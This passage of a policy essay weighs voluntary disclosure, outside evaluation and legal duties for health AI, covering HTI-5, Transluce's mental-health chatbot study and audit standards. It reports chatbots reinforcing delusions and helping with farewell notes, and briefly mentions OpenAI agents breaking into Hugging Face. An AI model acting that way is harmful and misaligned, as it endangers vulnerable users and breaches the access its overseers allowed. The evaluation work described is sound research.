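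Such costs would be easier to defend if they led to good evidence. Obermeyer cited reviews which found that many FDA-authorised AI devices relied on fairly small, single-site datasets and came with limited information about performance in real use. If he is right, a hospital can buy an authorised product and still not know how well it will work on its own patients.

Obermeyer would still give the FDA a role, but a different one. He wants the agency to measure how well a system predicts what its maker says it predicts, using data that represent the whole population and that the system has never seen. Testing on unseen data guards against overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. He wants Congress to exempt all predictive algorithms from device regulation, but only if they meet performance and safety standards that depend on the risk. Someone would have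 to set those standards and reject products that fail them.

Somebody would also have to keep the test data secret, which complicates the comparison with ImageNet. Once a company publishes a test set, any developer can train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and the data are no longer new. All openly released tests, including HealthBench, have this problem. A hidden test avoids it, but then the public has to trust whoever holds the data. Obermeyer suggests that the FDA or professional societies could hold it. He disclosed his own interest as a co-founder of Dandelion Health, a company that is building an evaluation service for heart-related AI with the American Heart Association.

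He also concedes in a footnote that while measuring predictions is enough to replace the FDA's current accuracy checks, only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better when doctors use the tool. A sepsis tool could predict very well and still help nobody if its alerts came after treatment had begun.

His testimony is therefore good evidence against the current form of FDA review and for measuring performance in public, but much weaker evidence for letting companies choose their own measurements.

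### How silence can give a company away

A company with an excellent result will publish it without prompting. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a company with a mediocre result has reason to publish too, because buyers who know it could have disclosed its result will hold its silence against it.

Suppose many companies sell sepsis tools, and their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, and hospitals pay according to the quality they expect. If every company stays silent, hospitals treat each tool as average, or 50. A company with a score of 80 would earn more by publishing its score, so it does, and so does every other company above 50. Hospitals then realise that the silent companies must score between 0 and 50, and they lower their estimate to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now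 do better by publishing, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 12.5. This continues until all but the very worst companies have published. Economists call this process unravelling, and in theory it makes nearly every company disclose without any law.

Publishing usually costs something, such as the price of a proper study. Suppose it costs 10 on the same scale as quality. A company then publishes only if its quality minus 10 is more than the average quality of the silent companies. If every company below some threshold *t* stays silent, their average is *t*/2. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

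| Round | Hospitals' estimate of a silent company, no cost | Companies that publish, no cost | Hospitals' estimate of a silent company, cost of 10 | Companies that publish, cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 | Above 60 |
| 2 | 25 | Above 25 | 30 | Above 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 20 | Above 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Above 6.25 | 15 | Above 25 |
| Where it ends | 0 | All but the very worst | 10 | Above 20 |

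When disclosure has a cost of 10, the fifth of companies that score below 20 stay silent. Hospitals assume that each of them scores 10, which is correct on average, but they can't tell a company that scores 2 from one that scores 18. The threshold for publishing is always twice the cost, so any saving lowers it by double that amount, and at a cost of 50 no company publishes. Supporters of voluntary disclosure can reasonably conclude that governments should make disclosure cheaper before they make it compulsory. A shared test set lowers the cost because companies that use it don't have to build their own.

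The economist Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that companies in a market like this one may disclose more than is worthwhile, because part of what each gains from publishing is business taken from a rival. If so, forcing the fifth of companies that don't disclose to pay for studies would be a waste. This argument seems much less persuasive for a sepsis tool than for furniture, because when a hospital learns that its tool misses half of sepsis cases and buys a better one, patients gain as well as the rival vendor.

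### What the argument takes for granted

The argument fails if companies can lie without being caught. If a company with a score of 10 could safely claim 90, hospitals would ignore every claim, and honest companies would have no reason to pay for a study. Something has to make false claims risky, such as a court, an auditor or a customer who can rerun the test. Voluntary disclosure may therefore still rely on the law against fraud.

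For voluntary disclosure to work, readers also have to be able to check companies' claims. They can check HealthBench scores, but not OpenAI's reported 71% fall in flagged factual problems. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, and a fully sceptical reader would assume it was high. Selective disclosure, in which a company publishes only its favourable results, works only as long as readers don't assume that missing results are bad.

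Grossman's paper also covered warranties, which can help when a seller can't prove quality in advance. A sepsis vendor could promise a refund if its tool missed more than an agreed share of cases. This promise would be expensive for a vendor with a bad tool, so a refusal to make it would give the hospital some evidence about the tool's quality. The hospital would still need to count the missed cases itself.

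Buyers must also know that the company has a result to hide. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a company with bad news can pass for one with no news. In the example with no cost of publishing, suppose that one company in ten has never measured its quality and that hospitals can't tell which. These companies have nothing to report, and their average quality is 50. Companies that have tested and scored below about 24 can then hide among them by staying silent. This is a serious problem for health AI, where a vendor can plausibly say that it has never tested its tool on a particular group of patients, and may even prefer not to find out how it performs.

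In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin used a laboratory experiment to test the assumption that buyers are sceptical enough. They gave one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could show the number to a second player or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If everybody reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, the second player would take silence to mean 1, and every sender with a higher number would reveal it.

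Senders revealed high numbers but often kept low ones to themselves. Withholding them benefited the senders because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, and the senders were right on average about how the guessers would react. The guessers kept making mistakes unless they received repeated feedback about the true numbers.

Even a minority of trusting buyers can keep many companies silent. In the sepsis example, suppose that a quarter of hospitals treat every silent company as average and the rest reason correctly. If publishing cost nothing, companies below 20 would stay silent, the same share as when publishing costs 10 and all hospitals reason correctly. If a quarter of hospitals were trusting and publishing also cost 10, companies below 36 would stay silent.

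The feedback finding suggests that the argument should work best for buyers who can find out when a tool was wrong. A hospital that buys several tools, tracks their errors and talks to other hospitals can learn what a vendor's silence usually means, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash may never find out whether the answer was wrong. We can't estimate the share of hospital buyers who are too trusting from experiments that used students and small payments, and a purchasing committee is probably harder to fool than a laboratory volunteer.

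In another experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the same researchers required senders to report truthfully but let them make their reports as complicated as they liked. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. So forcing companies to disclose information doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it, and a long list of required facts could confuse readers even if no one intended it to.

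### The source attributes and their removal

The US health department has now put much of this view into practice for software inside hospitals. Its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health-record systems. ONC calls the certification programme voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), ASTP/ONC's proposal for the new rule, cites a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors had certified software. A condition of certification therefore affects almost every hospital in the country.

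HTI-1, a rule that ONC (2024) published that January, required vendors to make 31 source attributes available for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that they supplied with certified software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay for hospitals, these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how its developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors had to tell users whether the tool relied on particular demographic data and which uses were out of scope.

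The hospital in the earlier example, which knew only that a sepsis tool was 90% accurate, could have used this list to answer several of its questions. For example, it could have compared the test patients with its own and checked whether the vendor had validated the tool anywhere else. Vendors wrote the entries themselves, so the hospital would have had claims to check rather than an independent assessment. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, so it regulated their conduct as well as their disclosure.

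ONC's final rule HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), released on 26 October 2026, removes both duties. ONC justifies its cuts partly by predicting that lower barriers to entry will increase competition among vendors of certified software and give healthcare providers "more choices to meet their health IT needs". It adds that developers will have more time to support their customers' specific needs.

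According to Nonalgorithmic, the department gave three reasons for dropping the source attributes in particular: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the department, when it first made the proposal, also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI.

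The department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this is the present value of about $108 million a year, continuing indefinitely. The total covers 14 certification criteria the rule removes and seven it revises, so it doesn't show how much the source attributes cost. It also doesn't subtract the cost of the time hospitals will spend asking vendors for the same facts.

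Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the people who commented on the source attributes opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, rather than clinicians at the bedside. This objection seems right. HTI-1 let vendors put the information behind a link, so a busy nurse did not need to see it, and a purchasing team might read it once before signing a contract for years. The unravelling argument also requires only the reader who decides whether to buy to be sceptical.

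Commenters also disputed the claim that the information had little value. WEDI, a health-technology industry group, wrote that physicians had told it the decision-support requirement was valuable. The National Rural Health Association said it had supported HTI-1 partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent. Neither comment included data on how often anyone used the source attributes or whether they prevented a bad purchase. The department also had little time to collect such data, because it proposed the removal before the requirement had been in force for a year.

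The department gave way on other points, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed and retaining privacy and security requirements that WEDI and others wanted to keep. It went ahead with its plan for the source attributes despite the opposition, which suggests that this was a considered choice.

There is some tension in the department's reasoning. If hospitals ignored the source attributes when they were freely available, they have little apparent reason to insist on the same facts once they have to negotiate for them. If purchasing teams did use them, the bedside evidence is a poor measure of their worth. The department could fairly answer that hospitals will now ask for fewer and more useful facts, but that depends on hospitals having staff who know what to ask for and enough bargaining power to get it.

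HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review sent to Congress.

| Safeguard for a predictive tool in certified software | Until 28 December 2026 | From 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about training data, testing and performance | The vendor must make 31 source attributes available | The hospital has to ask, and can write the answers into its contract |
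| Risk management by the developer | A condition of certification | The developer's choice, unless a contract or the FDA requires it |
| FDA review | Applies if the tool is a medical device | No change |
| A clinician's ability to review the basis for advice | A condition for staying outside device review | No change |
| Protection against discrimination | Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk | No change |

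Nonalgorithmic argues that the discrimination rule is now the only federal protection for tools outside device review. This slightly overstates the gap, because a vendor that stops explaining its tool to clinicians could lose its exemption from that review. However, vendors largely judge for themselves whether they qualify, since they don't have to apply to the FDA for software outside device review. The discrimination rule binds the hospital, which will now have to ask the vendor whether a tool uses race or age.

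A large enough customer can find out a great deal by contract. In a Medicare pilot that used AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors within three months, over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and other problems. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. Nonalgorithmic draws these facts from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit. Medicare had enough power over its vendors to make them answer, but it did not tell the public. A small rural hospital has much less power and will seldom replace its whole record system over one vendor's unsatisfactory reply.

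### What vendors' conduct could show

HTI-5 will create something like a natural experiment. Vendors have had to provide the same 31 facts for two years, and HTI-5 removes that requirement at the end of December. If the unravelling argument holds, vendors with good tools will keep publishing them, and hospitals will think less of vendors that stop.

The first few months will provide little evidence of whether vendors will keep disclosing voluntarily, because they have already written the entries for their existing tools and leaving them in place takes almost no work. When the department proposed dropping a separate requirement for lists of implanted devices, it argued that vendors would keep the feature because removing it would be costly and against their customers' interests. WEDI doubted such reasoning, warning in comments reported by TechTarget that developers might leave their products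 alone at first but remove older capabilities as the products evolved.

New tools and major updates will therefore be a better test, because vendors have to pay for new entries. If vendors publish all 31 facts about a sepsis tool launched in 2027, customers are probably rewarding openness. If they describe the intended use but omit the validation results, that looks like selective disclosure. A vendor might also send full answers to a large hospital group and only a brochure to a small one, which would mean that access to the information depends on bargaining power.

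It will be harder to interpret a vendor's decision to stop publishing. Its results may be poor, or no customer may ever have asked for them. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the tools on hospitals' own patients. If the vendors that stopped publishing had worse tools, and hospitals paid them less or bought elsewhere, the market would be working roughly as Grossman and Milgrom described. If vendors with good and bad tools stopped publishing at the same rate and lost no sales, it would be hard to claim that buyers demand evidence.

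Any such study needs a record of what vendors disclosed before the change. HTI-1 required vendors to show the source attributes to users of their software, not to the public, so outside researchers can't simply collect them from websites. Hospitals would have to copy the attributes before a software update removes them.

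## The case for outside evaluators let in by agreement

When a company reports that its chatbot handles health questions well, it has usually designed and scored the test itself. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a Stanford workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Some people who share her distrust don't want to wait for legislators. They think a company's claims deserve belief once outsiders with real access have tested the system and published the results, and that companies can agree to this by contract.

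Companies have their own reasons to sign such contracts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, argued in *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments may confirm a developer's safety claims, add independence to its methods and bring in expertise it lacks. The forum recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the company. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leading companies went further in September 2026 and committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or nobody acts on their findings.

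### Simulated patients in a crisis

The best example in health so far comes from Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. On 31 August 2026 it published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

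Instead of using real patients, Transluce wrote profiles of 157 users, many designed as difficult edge cases, and had software play each user in conversation with the models. A profile might describe a man who has barely slept for three days and thinks his neighbours are sending him coded messages by radio. He might open with a harmless question about shortwave frequencies and only later ask for help decoding the messages. A test with only one question and one answer would miss the point at which the model starts to go along with him. The simulations ran to more than 50,000 conversations and a million messages, or about 20 messages per conversation.

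Using the same 157 profiles throughout also made the models comparable. Real users of one chatbot may seem to fare worse than users of another because sicker people chose the first, but that can't explain a difference between chatbots that talked to the same simulated users.

Automated judges then scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach human support. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the list. Clinicians understand fairly well how half of these behaviours affect people in crisis. The other half, which Transluce identified during the work, are more exploratory, so a high score on one of them is weaker evidence of harm.

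This design depends on two pieces of software, one that imitates distressed people and one that grades the replies. Transluce checked both against human labels, ran automated diagnostics, and used anonymised data about real traffic from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Small errors by a judge matter most for the best models. Suppose a judge wrongly flags two in every 100 harmless conversations. A model that never reinforced a delusion would appear to do so 2% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 80% would score 80.4%. Readers can therefore trust a large gap between two models even if the judge is imperfect, but they shouldn't give much weight to a gap between 2% and 4%.

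They can also check the judge themselves, because Transluce released the transcripts, more than a million verdicts, the user profiles and the scoring rubrics in a dataset called SimMH-Chat. A psychiatrist who distrusts the scoring can read a hundred conversations and count the verdicts she would overturn. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with the company's own mental health figures from October 2025.

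### What the simulations showed

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce also found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and connected users to human support much more often.

These results support OpenAI's claim that its models had become better at responding to people in crisis. Transluce, an outsider using its own test, also found an improvement. The sizes of the two improvements can't be compared because OpenAI and Transluce used different cases and standards.

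A rate of 36% is still poor. Transluce made the test conversations hard on purpose, so the rate doesn't mean that a third of real users with delusions get the wrong answer. But rates among current models range from 2% to 36%, and a competitor's much lower rate suggests that the worst models could do considerably better.

The finding of "almost no cases" is also much more certain for the newer models as a group than for any one of them, because it pools results from many models. If the conversations were divided evenly among the 77 variants, each variant had about 650, or about four with each simulated user. If a third of those 650 concerned suicide, a variant that made no serious mistakes in them could still have a true failure rate of about one in 70 in such conversations.

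The remaining problems tended to appear when a user presented the situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with stories about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and the few remaining cases in which models helped someone prepare for death often involved farewell notes. In an interview for Axios' *Study* (2026), Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said that models "aren't great at detecting" the distress behind such requests. A company that measured only how its model answers open statements of suicidal intent could report excellent results and miss these problems.

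Transluce also investigated the difference between a model's application programming interface (API) and the app the public uses, which most outside testers can't examine. Testers normally use the API, which lets a developer's software send messages straight to the model. In the app, the company may add its own instructions, filters and warnings, so it can always respond to a bad API result by saying that the app is safer.

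OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access, which it used to compare how their models behave in the apps and through the API. The apps showed banners pointing users to sources of help, but otherwise the models were not generally safer there. This makes ordinary API testing more credible, at least for these companies and these behaviours, and weakens the standard reply that its results don't carry over to the apps. Transluce needed the companies' cooperation to show that outsiders can learn a good deal without it.

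Transluce could test the older generation of models only through the API because the companies had already removed those models from their apps. Transluce warns that the 69% to 82% range may therefore not match what people experienced when they talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

A more basic doubt is whether simulated users behave enough like real ones. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, Jared Moore, a researcher who had earlier tested chatbots with invented prompts, became convinced that simulations weren't enough and wanted to see how these problems arise in real conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) therefore built DelusionEval, which gives a model the earlier part of a real transcript from someone who reported psychological harm and examines how the model responds to the next message.

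The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Real transcripts show how people spiral, but they come only from people who were harmed and chose to share their chats, and the earlier replies came from whatever chatbot those people were using. Simulated users can react to the model under test and talk to all 77 variants, but they are invented. Doing well on both would justify more confidence in a model than doing well on either alone.

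### What the companies supplied

Transluce's announcement credits three of the eight developers with special help:

| Developer | Anonymised information about real mental health chats | Privileged access for comparing app and API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | None reported | Yes |
| Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | None reported | None reported |

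The information about real chats made the simulated users more realistic. Transluce also turned it into a public dataset, MHUsage, which describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health without exposing their conversations. Until then, outsiders had relied mainly on summaries the companies chose to publish. Because the data came from only these two chatbots, the simulated users may be less like people who talk to Gemini or DeepSeek.

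Transluce could still examine the other five developers' models, and it published those results alongside the rest. This is an important strength of the voluntary approach for products that anyone can use. A company that offers no help can withhold its app data and internal records, but it can't easily keep a determined outsider from talking to its model. A hospital's sepsis tool, by contrast, can't be tested without a copy of the software and patients' records, so a vendor's refusal could prevent any outside test.

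Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A journalist or a rival laboratory can compare it with the terms another evaluator accepted, and the next evaluator can ask a company for terms at least as good. But the template gives only the common starting text, so it may not show changes that one of the companies negotiated to its own copy.

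*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract between a company and an evaluator specify what the evaluator may see, how it must protect confidential material, how it stays independent, and what legal protection it has. Security terms can include the company's right to revoke access. The paper accepts that a developer has to guard its secrets but warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment or its credibility.

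Publication is probably the most important term. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed that evaluators keep full editorial control and publish both their findings and their evidence. A company could ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

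Transluce published results that reflected badly on earlier models from all three companies that helped it, and it published the transcripts too. Whatever the exact wording of its agreements, this is better evidence of its freedom to publish than a general promise of editorial control would be.

### AEF-1 and what evaluators must reveal about themselves

Readers also need to know about the evaluator. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued a standard for this purpose, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), with a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, contributed to the standard and has since used it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as covering independence, access and transparency. Transluce published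 an AEF-1 disclosure with its mental health evaluation.

In each of these areas, the disclosure addresses a different reason to doubt a favourable result. The evaluator may have wanted to please the company, seen too little to find a problem, or found one and been unable to tell anyone. On independence, an evaluator has to state that the company did not exercise organisational or financial control over it, and to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

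Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, so it was reporting its compliance with a standard it had helped create. This is common in young professions and is not a sign of bad faith, but it means outsiders should criticise the standard as well as the evaluations. One outsider has done so.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 leaves large gaps, even though it is much longer than the one-page policy that medical journals use. Its question about employment covers only people who work for the company while evaluating it. Someone who left last month, or hopes to start next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

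Bak-Coleman gives examples of possible conflicts of interest. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. A co-author of Transluce's mental health report had consulted for OpenAI on AI's power to persuade, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, one of the models in the report. In a third case, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a research company, would be one of its outside assessors, although OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement.

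None of this shows that anybody slanted a finding. GPT-4o was among the worst performers in Transluce's report, which is hard to reconcile with a favour to OpenAI. But Bak-Coleman is right about the standard, and the checklist looks easy to fix by asking about the past four years and any job under discussion. The checklist missed the conflict, but Bak-Coleman found the job talks in disclosures that METR itself published with the assessment.

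### Graded audits

Even a fully independent evaluator may see little of the system being evaluated. Outside auditors of AI typically get only the public API and rarely examine training data, code or documentation, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Yet a company can call its system "independently tested" whether evaluators spent a week prompting it or a year working inside the company's offices.

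In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and 47 co-authors (2026) start from the premise that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. They propose grading audits by four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to succeed even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require deeper access to non-public information and justify more confidence.

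Grades would help a hospital that is considering an assistant built on a general model. It could accept the lowest grade for a tool that drafts appointment letters and demand a higher one for a tool that advises on drug doses. But the grade would show how thoroughly evaluators had examined the system, and the hospital would still have to read the findings to learn how well it performed.

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop such audits. By August it had tried a way around one of the main obstacles to access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this obstacle in detail. An evaluator who tests a model through its owner's API has to send the owner the test questions, which can then leak into training. The alternative is for the owner to hand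 over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which companies almost never do.

AVERI and Google tested a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. Both sides first approved the software that would run there. Google then loaded the model's encrypted weights, and AVERI supplied encrypted safety questions that the model had never seen. The hardware produced a signed record of which software had run. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This process kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI.

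This keeps the questions new, which a public benchmark such as HealthBench can't do. A similar arrangement might let a hospital test a vendor's sepsis tool on its own patients' records without giving the vendor the records or taking the vendor's model. That would be especially useful when a vendor's main excuse for refusing a test is protecting trade secrets.

The pilot still required some trust in Google. Part of its code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of what had run. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report. The public got a description of the method but no safety score, so people could learn that a secure test is possible but not whether Gemini passed. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes this problem.

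Funding is another obstacle. AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, though several of the companies give it free use of their models. Philanthropy has paid for much outside testing, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". This would remove an auditor's most obvious reason to go easy on a company, which is the fear of being replaced by someone more lenient the next year.

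### Certifying hospitals

A private certificate for hospital AI tools could cover things that a chatbot evaluation can't. In June 2025, the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most American hospitals, partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. That September they published guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, check tools for bias, monitor how well they work after installation, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

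The guidance was voluntary. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and then a voluntary certificate for hospitals that met the resulting standards.

The plan has a good chance of influencing hospitals because the Joint Commission is behind it. Hospitals already admit the Commission's inspectors, and its accreditation can satisfy Medicare's conditions for participation. An AI certificate would not automatically have that legal effect, but hospital managers already take the Commission's opinion seriously.

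Such a certificate would cover the hospital's conduct, not the accuracy of any one product. A certified hospital could still run a mediocre sepsis tool, but it should notice the problem sooner because someone would be counting the missed cases. The hospital would also need information from the vendor to check for bias. If certification required hospitals to obtain this information through their purchasing contracts, it could partly replace the federal source attributes.

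Private certification has its own conflicts of interest. A certifier that depends on fees from hospitals has some reason not to fail many of them, and technology companies in a coalition have an interest in standards their products can meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. One example would be a hospital that displays a certificate but publishes no error rates.

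### When the company says no

All of these arrangements need the company's consent, so the company can refuse, limit or end access. This is the main objection to relying on them, and plenty of evidence supports it.

An agreement to let in an outside evaluator can provide little oversight. After METR worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 and with Anthropic on Claude, some people took it for an auditor. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explaining that the work had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements and did not provide "meaningful oversight".

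Better terms can still exclude the most important question. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR sent three researchers to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But MINT Research reports that the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how to address it. For a health chatbot, the equivalent would be an evaluator who could document dangerous advice but couldn't investigate how training had led the model to give it.

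Supporters reply that published terms make such limits visible. We know about the gap in the Hugging Face investigation because its scope is public. Outsiders could only guess at the limits under METR's early non-disclosure agreements. Readers who know that nobody examined the training can avoid drawing conclusions about it. Published terms also let buyers compare companies. If two developers let evaluators into their apps and a third refuses, buyers can hold that against the third, as they can with silence about test results.

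I find this reply persuasive for limits that someone has written down. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* offers a useful way to apply it.

 

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines the terms and length of evaluators' access, and whether they can publish, replicate and continue the evaluation. Transluce does well on publication, and anyone can rerun its simulations on models that remain available through an API. Continuing the work is harder, because another comparison of apps with APIs, or new data on real conversations, would again need the companies' agreement. The paper recommends written access terms that last several years, which would at least stop a company from withdrawing quietly after one bad report.

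Published terms help much less with pressure that the contract doesn't cover. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 can't remove the influence of hoped-for future access. An evaluator who wants an invitation next year may choose a milder test or softer wording this year, and no clause or checklist would record it. There is also no contract to publish when a company turns an evaluator away at the start. Evaluators could reduce this second problem by publishing a list of the access they asked for and didn't get, though they might lose the next invitation by doing so.

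The selection of evaluators has the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies picked, and it proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This body could take the choice of evaluator away from the companies that joined, but a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless a law obliged it to take part, such as the audit requirement that Illinois will apply from 2028.

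## The case for legal duties and regulators who can act

A law can make disclosure compulsory. Supporters of legal duties think this matters more than anything a company might volunteer, because the results patients most need are often the ones a company would rather withhold. OpenAI reported a 71% fall in flagged factual problems without giving the starting rate. A regulator with the power to demand records could make it disclose that rate, which readers cannot do. The regulator could also require OpenAI's rivals to report the same rate, measured in the same way, and order a company to withdraw a product that performed too badly.

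Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, made an early version of this argument about Google, which had published findings about its medical AI in a scientific journal. She accepted that publication brought some academic scrutiny but thought this was too low a standard for use in real care. She wanted someone to examine the system at each hospital that customised it. With no mandate for independent testing, she said, "we have to rely on the company's words". Outsiders can test products that anyone can open in a browser, and have since tested Google's chatbots, but they still have to rely on the company's word about software that runs only inside hospitals.

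The same dispute arose on a larger scale when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) quotes both sides. The American Legislative Exchange Council preferred voluntary codes and industry standards to government regulation of a new technology. The Center for American Progress replied that voluntary measures would fail because assessments had to affect what developers care about most. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, objected more specifically that a certificate generally shows only that a developer followed guidelines that it, or its industry, had written.

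NTIA recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems where agencies have the legal authority to require them. But commenters disagreed about whether AI could be audited properly before experts had agreed on criteria. Some also warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its product look better than it is. Mozilla argued that an audit is worthwhile only if the auditor is independent enough and has enough access. So even people who wanted compulsory audits didn't think every audit would be adequate.

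Legal duties also differ in how much discretion they leave the company. Some require it to publish information, some to allow an audit, and some to get approval before it sells a product.

### Duties to publish

California has the best-known duty to publish. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on the most powerful AI models and asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies would publish information about their systems, outsiders would have ways to check it, and the government would collect reports of harm after release. The report took no position on any bill.

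Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) that September. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. With every new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of those risks and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The developer must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

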